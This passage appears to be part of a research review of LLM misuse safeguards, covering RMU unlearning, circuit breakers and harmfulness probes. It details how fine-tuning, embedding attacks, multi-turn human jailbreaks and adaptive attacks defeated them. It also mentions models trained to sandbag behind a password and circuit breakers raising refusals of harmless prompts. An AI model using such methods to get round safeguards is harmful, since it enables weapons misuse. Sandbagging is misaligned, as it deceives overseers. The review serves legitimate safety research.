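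Arditi and Chughtai had reached a similar conclusion in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (July 2024) by removing a single direction from the activations at every layer, which brought the score to 54.2%. Łucki and colleagues improved on this method by finding a separate direction for each layer.

Their results are limited because WMDP measures which letter a model prefers, and an attack can restore that preference without restoring the model's ability to explain anything, which an attacker who wants instructions would need. The best adversarial texts recovered most of the accuracy the RMU model had lost but didn't always restore its ability to converse. Other texts did restore it, but the model's answers to WMDP questions were then often wrong and overconfident. This objection applies less to fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned RMU model also scored 58.0% on MMLU, about the same as the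 original, although MMLU is a multiple-choice test too.

### A test with separate facts

Fine-tuning could teach a model new information as well as reveal what it retained after unlearning. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information From Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes an experiment to separate these effects. The researchers unlearned a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, then retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. Because knowing the year of one event doesn't help with the year of another, if accuracy on the remaining facts goes back up, those facts must have survived in the weights.

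They also said precisely what removal would mean. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but imagine a world in which it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that instead. Unlearning has removed the fact if the weights afterwards offer no clue about which of the two worlds the model came from. In symbols,

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ is the weights after ordinary training, $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition makes sense only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

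Deeb and Roger used the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Besides the historical dates, they tested unlearning on groups of unrelated MMLU subjects and on a version of WMDP from which they had removed questions that share information. They tried RMU and two other methods. Gradient difference trains the model in reverse on the forget set and normally on the retain set, and the other method trains it on wrong answers. They tuned each method so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on the material it was meant to keep.

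The recovery rate was at least 88% for everything the model had learned in its original training. This rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It isn't directly comparable to the 94% in the previous experiment, because it is a share of total accuracy, and a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. For a model that started at 64.4%, an 88% recovery rate would mean a score of about 57%, or roughly four-fifths of its accuracy above chance. As a share of total accuracy, the recovery from Łucki and colleagues' fine-tuning of RMU would be 97%.

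Deeb and Roger lowered the weight of the retain loss, and in some runs removed it, to test whether it was accidentally protecting the hazardous knowledge. Damaging the model more did not make the removal more thorough. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retained material to 25%, retraining recovered much of the forgotten material.

The exception was a set of birthdays of invented people, which the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU still failed there, but the recovery rate for the two other methods was under 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and so easier to remove. Many unlearning experiments use facts that researchers have taught a model for the purpose, so they may make a method look stronger than it is. The birthdays also served as a control. A model that had never seen any of them reached at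 most 31.2% after retraining, so the retraining taught it little about the held-out people.

A low recovery rate would not prove removal either, because a method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might survive retraining without having removed anything. Deeb and Roger tried to build a difficult case of this kind by teaching birthdays to the first half of the network, then training only the second half to suppress some of them while keeping others. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. They also point out that their test works for separate facts and would be hard to adapt to a skill such as programming, whose parts depend on one another. Much of what makes a weapons expert useful is probably closer to a skill than to a set of separate facts.

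### Eight methods and eleven attacks

Two studies tested only a handful of methods, so RMU could have been merely a weak example. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from the eight-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3, then tested the results with five attacks that changed only the input and six tampering attacks.

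Besides RMU, the methods included representation rerouting (RR), the main circuit-breaker method, and TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), Representation Noising (RepNoise) and PullBack & proJect (PB&J) also alter what the model computes on hazardous text, and RMU + LAT combines RMU with adversarial training on the model's internal activations. The table shows accuracy on WMDP biology, where the original model scored 70%.

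| Method | After unlearning | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.78 |
| RMU + LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |

The last column combines forgetting with usefulness and does not count the attacks. It is the fall in WMDP accuracy minus the fall in general ability, divided by the largest possible fall in accuracy, from the original score to chance. General ability is a weighted average in which the conversation test counts for half. RR's accuracy fell by 44 points out of a possible 45 and its general ability by about 1, which gives 0.96. TAR's accuracy fell by 42 points, but its general ability fell by 38, mostly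 because it could barely write fluent text. It scored 0.12 on the conversation test, compared with 0.78 for the original model.

No method both kept the model useful and resisted tampering. Within 16 training steps and 128 examples, fine-tuning undid every method that kept the model useful, restoring more than 30 points of accuracy each time. A single step restored over 25 points for six of the eight methods. Only TAR resisted, with just one of nine fine-tuning attacks gaining more than 10 points against it. Che and colleagues call this robustness "unremarkable" because the model had lost its fluency, which left little that an attacker could recover or a user would want.

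The ranking holds for one small model, and the researchers trained nearly all the safeguarded versions themselves, on limited data. A developer with more time might have tuned some of them better. The general pattern is harder to explain this way, because it appears across methods with quite different designs and agrees with two experiments on other versions of the problem.

### Hiding and removing

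Łucki and colleagues concluded that existing unlearning methods are "not different from safety training". They consider unlearning to have failed if an attacker can recover substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by changing them with data largely unrelated to the hazardous subject. RMU failed by that standard. The standard also led them to exclude a method that did better than RMU on WMDP. That method uses a detector to corrupt inputs about hazardous subjects before they reach the model, which retains its hazardous knowledge. They regard it as a safety filter, though a user who sees only the model's answers might not be able to distinguish it from unlearning.

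Li and colleagues designed RMU for hosted models with that user in mind. Against such a user, hiding knowledge well may protect nearly as well as removing it. None of the four most successful attacks on RMU in Łucki and colleagues' table was directly available to that user. Three of them change the model or its activations. Anyone can type the fourth, adversarial text, but Łucki and colleagues needed the model's internals to find it. They acknowledged that their access went beyond what RMU was designed for, but defended the test, arguing that unlearning is claimed to remove knowledge from the weights and that powerful open models make such access increasingly realistic.

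RMU also appears to be weaker against ordinary users than its first tests implied. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), co-written by Nathaniel Li, the first author of the WMDP paper, people recovered knowledge from RMU models by writing jailbreaks by hand over several turns of conversation. Deeb and Roger use this as their main reason for requiring that the information be removed. They concede that safety may require only that it be hard enough to get. But nobody can try every jailbreak, so measurements of that difficulty tend to be too optimistic, whereas showing that the information is gone would settle the matter for every attack.

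Che and colleagues argue that evaluators could test a model by tampering with it even if it will stay on the company's servers, much as engineers test a building under loads well beyond those they expect. On 64 of their 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much unlearned knowledge as the best input attack. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied an attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. A model that withstands fine-tuning will therefore probably withstand new jailbreaks too.

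A safeguard that fails under fine-tuning can still resist input attacks. RR lost only 2 points to the best input attack but 40 to tampering, so a company that rejected every safeguard that fails under fine-tuning might discard some that would protect a hosted model well. Open-weight models leave much less to dispute, since Li and colleagues never claimed their method would stop an attacker from fine-tuning the weights.

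### Methods designed to resist relearning

Researchers call the recovery of unlearned material through further training "relearning". Two of the methods in the comparison were designed to prevent it. TAR largely succeeded but made the model less fluent, and RepNoise failed. RepNoise adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text, which is meant to leave less information for later training to use. Deeb and Roger tested a model supplied by RepNoise's developers. After searching more widely over training settings than they had needed to for other methods, they reached the same accuracy as they did by fine-tuning the original model. In Che and colleagues' comparison, which Domenic Rosati, the lead researcher on RepNoise, co-authored, the RepNoise model's accuracy rose from 29% to 65%.

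*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the training process explains why unlearned abilities return. The researchers trained a model to imitate the outputs of another model that had never seen the unwanted material, which is about the best result that unlearning by outputs can achieve. A little fine-tuning still brought the ability back, because training had changed the model's behavior but left much of the underlying ability in its weights. This is a problem for the standard inherited from privacy research, since two models can behave almost identically but relearn at very different speeds.

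One way to make unlearning harder to reverse is distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). The developer first unlearns the hazardous material with standard methods, then copies the resulting model and mixes random noise into the copy's weights. The developer then trains the noised copy to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. Hazardous knowledge that remains in the teacher but doesn't appear in its outputs does not pass to the student, and the noise has damaged the student's own copy of that knowledge. More noise gives more protection but takes more training to repair.

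On artificial language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computation. The method also made unlearning on WMDP more durable. RMU appeals to developers because it is a short fine-tuning run on a finished model, but this method needs more than half the computation of the original training. Large developers often distill their models anyway to make smaller and cheaper versions, and for them the unlearning step would add comparatively little computation.

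In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) argue that earlier methods fail because they target representations that are too general. A passage about a pathogen activates many of the same representations as any other passage of English or biology. Disrupting these shared representations harms general ability, and almost any later training repairs them, which would explain why training on Wikipedia text is enough to reverse RMU. Sondej and Yang's method, which edits a finished model with little compute, finds the directions that are common across texts and removes them from each update before applying it, so that the update changes only what is specific to the targeted fact. On biological and cybersecurity facts in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, they reported a far larger lasting drop in accuracy after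 a fine-tuning attack than circuit breakers achieved, with much less damage to general performance.

Both sets of results come from the methods' own designers. RMU also looked robust in its designers' tests, until outside researchers showed otherwise with adaptive attacks. The new claims are at least better specified, since the designers started from the relearning problem and measured accuracy after an attack. Others can also test the explanation behind CIR: if it is right, training on unrelated text should no longer restore the lost knowledge.

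Even if unlearning could withstand relearning, developers would still have to decide what to remove. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes that knowledge in fields such as cybersecurity and biology has both beneficial and harmful uses, and that a model may combine harmless pieces of information into something dangerous. Removing more of those pieces reduces the danger but makes the model less useful to doctors, vaccine researchers and network defenders. Li and colleagues thought this tradeoff was more favorable in biology than in cybersecurity, because some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programs, has few defensive uses. For the rest, they suggested that a company keep two models, an unlearned one for the public and the full one for people whose identity and purpose it has checked. A developer who releases the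 full model's weights cannot restrict access in this way.

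## Circuit breakers and the attacks that followed

Circuit breakers target harmful answers on any subject, whereas unlearning tries to make a model bad at a whole subject, such as virology. To build a circuit breaker, the developer collects examples of harmful answers and trains the model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to write one. A model with circuit breakers can keep its knowledge of viruses and explain vaccines to a student, but a request for help with a weapon should end in gibberish, even if a jailbreak has got past the model's refusals.

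Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced circuit breakers in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Most of them worked at Gray Swan AI, a security company, or the Center for AI Safety. Andy Zou had led the 2023 paper on automated jailbreaks. On Gray Swan's website, Zou and colleagues presented circuit breakers as a response to the concerns raised by "our attack from last July".

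### Aiming at the hazard

Refusal training teaches a model to enter an internal state that leads to a refusal. Zou and colleagues argue that the states that lead to harmful answers are still there, and that an attacker who gets past the refusal can reach them. Adversarial training often fails against attacks the developer didn't train on. Zou and colleagues describe these defenses using terms from hazard analysis, as Hendrycks and Mazeika had done two years earlier. Adversarial training removes particular vulnerabilities, and input filters reduce exposure to attacks. Circuit breakers aim to remove "intrinsic model hazards", meaning the model's ability to produce harmful output at all.

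The argument depends on Zou and colleagues' claim that the representation a model uses to write a harmful answer "is independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". If so, the developer doesn't need to foresee any attacks and only has to collect a good sample of the answers the model should never give. Later researchers tested this claim, and it turned out to be the argument's weak point.

They also saw that language models have an advantage over image classifiers, which make one decision per picture. A language model writes its answer token by token, so an attacker has to keep control throughout, and the defense has a new chance to interrupt at every step.

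### Representation rerouting step by step

The main version of the method is representation rerouting (RR). Like RMU, it trains a copy of the model against the frozen original, using two collections of text.

To build the circuit-breaker set, Zou and colleagues had a language model without safety training write short harmful requests and answers in many categories, then discarded any that closely resembled the prompts in their later tests. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound harmful.

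If a model already refuses well, as Llama-3 does, training text that begins with a harmful request may put it into its refusing state. Training will then change that state instead of the harmful one. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the requests and kept only the harmful answers, which lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also added examples of correct refusals to the retain set. Without these examples, the rate was 0.6%, but the model's general ability suffered.

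At each training step the developer draws a batch from each set and computes two losses. Let $h$ be the frozen model's representation of a piece of harmful text at a chosen layer, and $h'$ the representation in the copy under training. The rerouting loss is

$$L_{\text{reroute}}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{h\cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which measures how closely their directions agree. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The ReLU function returns the larger of this number and zero.

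Suppose the layer has only two numbers and the original representation is $(3,4)$, which has length 5. Early in training the copy might produce $(4,3)$, also of length 5. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding gives $12+12=24$, and dividing by $5\times5$ gives a similarity of 0.96, so the loss is still high. If training moves the representation to $(-4,3)$, the sum is $-12+12=0$ and the loss is zero. Going further to $(-3,-4)$ would give a similarity of −1, but the ReLU turns this into zero as well, so the loss would not fall any further. Making the vector longer doesn't lower the loss either, since $(6,8)$ has a similarity of 1 with $(3,4)$.

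The retain loss is the distance between the two models' representations of harmless text, much as in RMU. The developer adds the two losses with weights that change during training. At step $s$ of $T$ steps, the total is

$$L=\alpha\left(1-\frac{s}{2T}\right)L_{\text{reroute}}+\alpha\,\frac{s}{2T}\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues used $\alpha=10$ and 150 steps. At the first step the weight on rerouting is almost 10 and the weight on the retain loss almost zero. Halfway through they are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the last step both are 5. Training therefore begins by breaking the harmful representations with little regard for the rest of the model, then pays more and more attention to keeping harmless text as it was.

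The changes go into an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model's own. The procedure took 20 minutes on one graphics processor, a tiny fraction of the compute needed for adversarial training.

Zou and colleagues arrived at RR's cosine loss by modifying RMU, which pushes the model's representations of hazardous text toward one fixed random vector. They found RMU's loss awkward because the developer must tune the length of that vector. On Llama-3 it failed to converge when they applied it to harmful answers. On Mistral-7B, another small open model, it worked, and it lowered the average attack success rate to 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for RR. But the model scored lower on the MT-Bench conversation test with RMU's loss, at 7.1 compared with 7.5 for RR.

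RR also does not specify which new direction the harmful representations should take. In two dimensions, only two directions are at right angles to $(3,4)$, but there are far more in the 4,096 dimensions of a Llama-3-8B layer. In the examples that Zou and colleagues examined, the representations changed direction sharply from the tenth layer onward once harmful text appeared. In some, this happened before the model had written anything. In others, the model began a harmful answer and then switched to meaningless text.

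### The designers' results

Zou and colleagues tested the models on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests with standard attacks and a classifier to judge the answers. They left out its copyright questions, leaving 240 requests. Of these, 42 are about chemical and biological subjects, including drugs as well as weapons, and 52 are about cybercrime. The other 146 concern misinformation, harassment, other illegal activity and general harm. The averages below therefore measure resistance to harmful requests in general, and fewer than two in five of those requests are in the two categories most relevant to weapons.

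The table gives attack success rates in percent. The adversarially trained Mistral is R2D2, an earlier model trained against the automated search from 2023. Cygnet is a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling representations.

| Class of attack | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3 + RR | Cygnet | Mistral-7B | Mistral, adversarially trained | Mistral + RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
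| None (plain request) | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
| Automated search using the weights | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Prompts written by another language model | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Direct changes to the input's numbers | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 |
| Direct changes to internal activations | 91.2 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 |
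| Average of all ten tests | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |

General ability barely changed. Llama-3's MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 8.00 and Mistral's from 7.60 to 7.53, whereas the adversarially trained model scored 6.00. The attack that model had trained against succeeded 7.8% of the time, compared with 11.2% against RR, but the model did far worse than RR on most other attacks. This is what one would expect from Zou and colleagues' argument about adversarial training.

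The average depends heavily on which attacks are included. Three of the ten tests require more access than a chat window gives, because they involve writing the start of the model's answer, changing the numbers that represent the input, or changing the activations. These three account for two-thirds of Llama-3's 38.1% average. Without them, its average would be 17.8%, and RR would have lowered it to 2.4%, a similar proportional reduction.

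RR raised Llama-3's reliability from 0.4 to 1.4 "nines", the measure Hendrycks and Mazeika used. Cygnet reached 2.1 nines and also scored higher than the original Llama-3 on ability tests. Zou and colleagues describe Cygnet's reduction in harmful output as roughly two orders of magnitude, but the drop from 38.1% to 0.8% is a factor of about 48.

In one experiment, the researchers divided the training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate circuit breaker on each, and tested it on all six. Each worked well on its own category. Those trained on broad categories, such as illegal activities, worked better on the other categories than those trained on narrow ones, such as cybercrime. The method's protection against a kind of request therefore depends on how similar that request is to examples in the training data. A developer who wants to prevent weapons-related misuse has to include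 text about weapons, or very similar text, and so faces the same problem of choosing examples as the designers of an unlearning method.

### Detecting harmful states

Zou and colleagues also tried harmfulness probing, which monitors the model's representations without changing them. The developer trains a small classifier on the model's activations, using the same two sets of text. The classifier checks every token as the model writes, and if it flags one, the system stops and replaces the answer with a refusal.

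They set the threshold so that the probe would block about as many harmless requests as RR does. Across five tests on Llama-3, the average attack success rate fell from 32.6% to 9.0% with the simplest probe and 6.8% with a small neural network, compared with 3.1% for RR. On Mistral, the neural-network probe came closer to RR (14.3% compared with 11.2%) and beat it against attacks that directly changed the input's numerical representation. Zou and colleagues note that these tests favored the probes, because the attackers didn't know about them and didn't try to fool them.

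A probe still has practical advantages. It doesn't alter the model, so it can't damage the model's abilities, and a developer can adjust the probe's threshold without more training. AI companies have since built probes into their products.

### Images and agents

Models that accept images are exposed to an old problem, adversarial images. Zou and colleagues applied RR to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, an open model that accepts text and images, and attacked it with images altered by the search method that Mądry and colleagues used in 2017. The test set had 133 harmful pairs of image and text. The original model complied with 77.4% of them without an attack and 91.0% with one. A written instruction to avoid harmful answers reduced compliance without an attack to 12.0% but did not help against the altered images, which succeeded 96.2% of the time. With RR, the model complied with 2.3% without an attack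 and 14.3% with one, and its scores on two tests of general ability stayed within half a point of the original.

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't make image recognition robust. During training, they froze the part of the model that processes images and changed only the language part. An attacker can presumably still make the model misread a picture, but can no longer get harmful text that way so easily. The researchers also acknowledge that the method doesn't help where the misreading itself is the danger.

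The last test concerned agents, models that act by calling software tools. Llama-3 complied with 58% of 100 requests for harmful actions, and with 82% when the attacker forced it to begin with a tool call. RR lowered these rates to 8% and 14%. The categories Zou and colleagues name include cybercrime, disinformation, fraud and harassment, but none is chemical or biological. The image test also had no separate category for chemical or biological weapons. Its closest category to cyberweapons was malware, where compliance under attack fell from 100% to zero.

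### The first attacks

Within weeks of the release, other researchers were testing the published models. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) re-examined the original results for embedding attacks. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. An embedding attack adjusts those numbers directly instead of changing the words, so the attacker needs a copy of the model. Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 9.6% on Llama-3 with RR and 15.7% on Mistral.

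Schwinn and Geisler were suspicious of those figures. Earlier research on other kinds of model suggested that an attacker who could change the numbers without limit should always succeed, so a low rate pointed to a weak attack. They made three simple changes to the original attack, with no further tuning. The first two raised the rates to 51.7% and 57.2%. For the third, they collected several answers to each request and counted a success if any was harmful. This raised the rate to 100% on both models. That way of counting is more generous, but an attacker who owns the model can generate as many answers as he likes.

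Zou and colleagues had already called the embedding attack "an unrealistically strong threat model", and Schwinn and Geisler agree that this is true for proprietary models, whose users can only send text. They regard the attack mainly as a threat to open-weight models and as a way to check whether a robustness claim is too good to be true. They also broke three ordinary chatbots and open models at the same 100% rate, so against someone with the weights, circuit breakers did no better or worse than having no special defense.

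At about the same time, Confirm Labs published a second test, *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (2024). T. B. Thompson and M. Sklar reported that the RR model was "moderately" vulnerable when an automated search aimed for a different opening to the harmful answer. It was highly vulnerable to their own attack, which uses the model's internal activations to search for a fluent prompt. Both attacks need the model's weights during the search but produce prompts in ordinary text. Commenters objected that the first result came from a single harmful request. Thompson and Sklar's side replied that one easy failure is informative when the claim is about the worst case.

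Not every automated attack did well. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) presents a model that mass-produces adversarial text and tests it on a version of Llama-2-7B that the researchers had trained with the published circuit-breaker code. The attack succeeded on none of the 100 requests in their own test set and on 10 of 520 in AdvBench, a larger standard set. However, the attack was not adaptive, because the attack model had learned from the unprotected Llama-2. The researchers suspected that the few successes came from unfamiliar text that produced internal states absent from the circuit-breaker training data.

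### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Thompson and Sklar also found that the defense made Llama-3 refuse more harmless prompts. On prompts from OR-Bench, a collection written to provoke mistaken refusals, the original model refused 4% and the version with RR refused 38.5%.

Zou and colleagues had found that circuit breakers caused only a small increase in refusals of harmless requests. On 500 real, non-toxic requests from ChatGPT users, the refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model, refused 20.6% of them. In the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, one of the testers repeated the comparison on 200 such requests and got similar numbers. These results don't contradict the OR-Bench results, because ordinary users rarely ask anything that sounds dangerous, whereas OR-Bench consists entirely of questions that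 do.

The tester thought RR had made the model react to single words. For example, the model refused to help somebody with Covid who wanted treatment "without breaking the law". A commenter thought this was only part of the explanation, because the model also recognized harmful requests that contained no alarming words, including some in French. Another commenter doubted that refusing suspicious-sounding prompts was much of a flaw.

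For weapons-related misuse, the OR-Bench figure is probably the more important of the two, because people with a legitimate reason to ask about pathogens, toxins or software vulnerabilities ask questions that resemble an attacker's. A higher refusal rate also makes robustness figures harder to interpret, because a model that refuses more of everything will refuse more attacks too. This can't account for the whole improvement, since refusals of real requests rose by four points while the success rate of some attacks fell by 80. But part of the gain did come from a stricter threshold for refusing requests. The tester who made this argument still called the circuit-breaker paper "a major step forward in adversarial defense".

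### Conversations over several turns

Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and gets one answer, but real users talk back and forth. In August 2024, Li, Han and colleagues published *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, in which professional red teamers, people hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses, tested four defenses. Most of the red teamers had worked on at least three leading commercial models. They had only a chat window, with no access to weights, activations or probabilities.

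Up to three people independently tried to get a defended model to comply with each of the 240 HarmBench requests, for at most 30 minutes each. A jailbreak counted only after human review and a final check by GPT-4o. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks on the three defenses they could download, and counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded. All the defended models were versions of Llama-3-8B.

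| Defense | Six automated attacks combined | Human red teamers |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0.0% (designers' own tests) | 70.4% |

Latent adversarial training exposes the model to attacks on its activations during training, and DERTA teaches it to refuse even after it has begun to answer. RR resisted human attackers better than the other three defenses, but they still jailbroke it on about 124 of the 240 requests, and successful attacks took 13.9 minutes on average. Across the four defenses, more than nine in ten successful jailbreaks needed more than one turn.

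Cygnet's result is more surprising because it did worse than plain RR against human attackers after completely withstanding nine of the ten tests in the original paper. In July, a commenter on *Breaking Circuit Breakers* had already reported that someone had jailbroken it within three hours. The comparison is imperfect because Li and colleagues reached Cygnet through Gray Swan's API and may have used a different system prompt from its designers. Gray Swan's chat page ends a conversation once the breaker trips, but the API doesn't, so they counted only jailbreaks that came before the breaker tripped. Including later ones would have raised the rate to 77.5%.

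Li and colleagues warn against using the table to compare human and automated attacks directly. The human red teamers had several turns and several attempts, some automated attacks had access to the weights, and every attack had its own budget. Li and colleagues also note that a 30-minute limit may make the defenses look stronger than they are. The red teamers had to cover 240 requests, but a real attacker wants answers to only a few and could spend days on each.

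Their evidence about biology is narrower. It comes from attacks on a Llama-3 model treated with RMU, using 43 WMDP questions rewritten so that the model had to answer in its own words. The red teamers' success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined. But they had no technical training in biosecurity and had found 30 minutes too short, so the researchers removed the time limit and gave them 240 hours in total. They still succeeded less often than on HarmBench. Getting a model to write something harmful seems to be easier than getting specialist knowledge out of it, at least for people who can't tell whether an answer is correct.

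One red teamer complained that RR interfered with legitimate questions around a forbidden subject, because certain words were enough to make the model produce gibberish. After that the conversation was useless and the user had to start again. The model had lost 0.05 points on MT-Bench, but that benchmark doesn't detect this kind of damage.

### Why the premise failed

Almost a year later, a Microsoft team investigated why multi-turn jailbreaks work (Bullwinkel, Russinovich et al., 2025, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*). They used an automated attack that proceeds in small steps over a conversation and needs only ordinary chat access. It succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against the RR version of Llama-3-8B, only slightly less often than against the original model. The test covered ten harmful goals with 20 attempts each, so it is much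 narrower than HarmBench. The language model that judged the answers sometimes disagreed with the researchers, so they carried out five attacks by hand for the detailed analysis.

They first trained small classifiers to separate the RR model's representations of harmful answers from those of harmless ones, using the data that Zou and colleagues had used to build the defense. The classifier was 99.9% accurate on unseen answers of the same kind. They then ran the final, harmful answer from each of the five conversations through the model several times, each time with more of the preceding conversation before it. The classifier labeled fewer of the answer's tokens harmful when earlier exchanges were present, and the share usually dropped sharply with just one included. With the whole conversation, the model's representations of the answer looked more like those of the harmless data than those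 of the harmful data.

The model's representation of a harmful answer depends on what came before it, so an attacker can change the representation without changing the answer. This contradicts the premise behind circuit breakers. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that no single step of a multi-turn attack is openly harmful, so the model's representations stay in a "benign" region throughout and the breaker does not trigger. Putting the same conversation into one message gave almost the same result, which suggests that the context matters more than the number of turns.

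The analysis also counts against harmfulness probing. The classifiers that missed these answers were built from the same data as the probes Zou and colleagues had proposed, and in much the same way. Their near-perfect accuracy on familiar examples was a poor guide to how they would perform under attack. Five conversations are a small sample, but they are enough to show that the premise doesn't hold in general.

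The finding also suggests that developers might repair the defense by adding multi-turn conversations to the circuit-breaker set. Bullwinkel and colleagues call for defenses that close this gap and cite two methods from 2025, by Yousefpour and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues, that modify the rerouting and retain losses, but did not test either method.

### Adaptive attacks and the attacker's effort

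In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that language model researchers have neglected adaptive attacks, which became a standard test of defenses for image classifiers. They also argue that a convincing test needs plenty of computing power. They tested 12 published defenses this way. Most had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against circuit breakers, the attack succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests.

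Nasr and colleagues class circuit breakers among the defenses that train on existing attacks. That description is questionable because RR's training set contains harmful answers but no jailbreaks. The misclassification doesn't affect their result, but the failure of circuit breakers can't simply be attributed to training on the wrong attacks. Schwinn and Geisler had shown that someone with the weights could defeat circuit breakers, and the red teamers had shown that skilled people could do so about half the time by chatting with the model.

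The defense may still make attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues deliberately don't study how hard a defense is to break. They assume an attacker with large resources because they want to know whether it can be broken. By contrast, a commenter in the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers* argued that if an attacker needs four times as many runs to get an unreliable jailbreak, that is already a strong result against that class of attack.

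Attacks that repeat a request in many variations until one works provide a little evidence about circuit breakers. Their success rate rises with the number of attempts along a fairly regular curve. If a defense only lowers the curve's starting point, the attacker needs a fixed multiple of the original number of attempts to reach the same success rate. A defense that flattens the curve helps more, because the multiple grows with the success rate the attacker wants. John Hughes, commenting on his tests of such attacks, wrote that circuit breaking changes the slope "a bit" compared with ordinary Llama-3, while adversarial training in an earlier study had moved only the starting point. He expected separate classifiers on inputs and outputs to change the slope significantly.

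The value of making attacks harder depends on the misuse. It would reduce the number of casual users who get abusive messages out of a chatbot. But someone planning a biological attack needs only a handful of good answers and has months to get them, so the red teamers' average of 14 minutes for a successful attack on RR is not a serious obstacle. A provider may notice repeated attempts on a hosted model, but not on an open-weight one.

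A test from August 2026 bears on the original claim that circuit breakers remove the hazard itself. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) concerns models that researchers had trained to hide an ability by performing badly unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers then added RR to keep the ability hidden. A fixed edit to the activations had recovered almost all of the ability from the ordinary locked model, but it recovered none once RR was added. Fine-tuning and the other methods they tried recovered at most 19%. RR repeats its disruption each time the model processes text, so a single fixed change upstream has no lasting effect. The researchers limit their claim to the interventions they tested and note that stronger attacks, tailored to each input, do break circuit breakers.

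That is a better result against fine-tuning than RR had in Che and colleagues' comparison, where tampering restored most of the lost accuracy on WMDP biology. The way accuracy was measured may explain part of the difference. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* warns that RR works by corrupting text as the model writes it, so a test that reads only a single answer letter can overstate how much ability an attack has recovered. The same experiment also shows that the hazardous ability was still in the weights and the RR adapter only blocked access to it. The model scored within 0.04 of its original accuracy when given the password, and it returned to its earlier state when the researchers removed the adapter.

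## Safeguards trained to survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge that RMU had hidden, and Che and colleagues found the same for representation rerouting. In 2023 and 2024, several research groups trained models in ways meant to make later fine-tuning fail.

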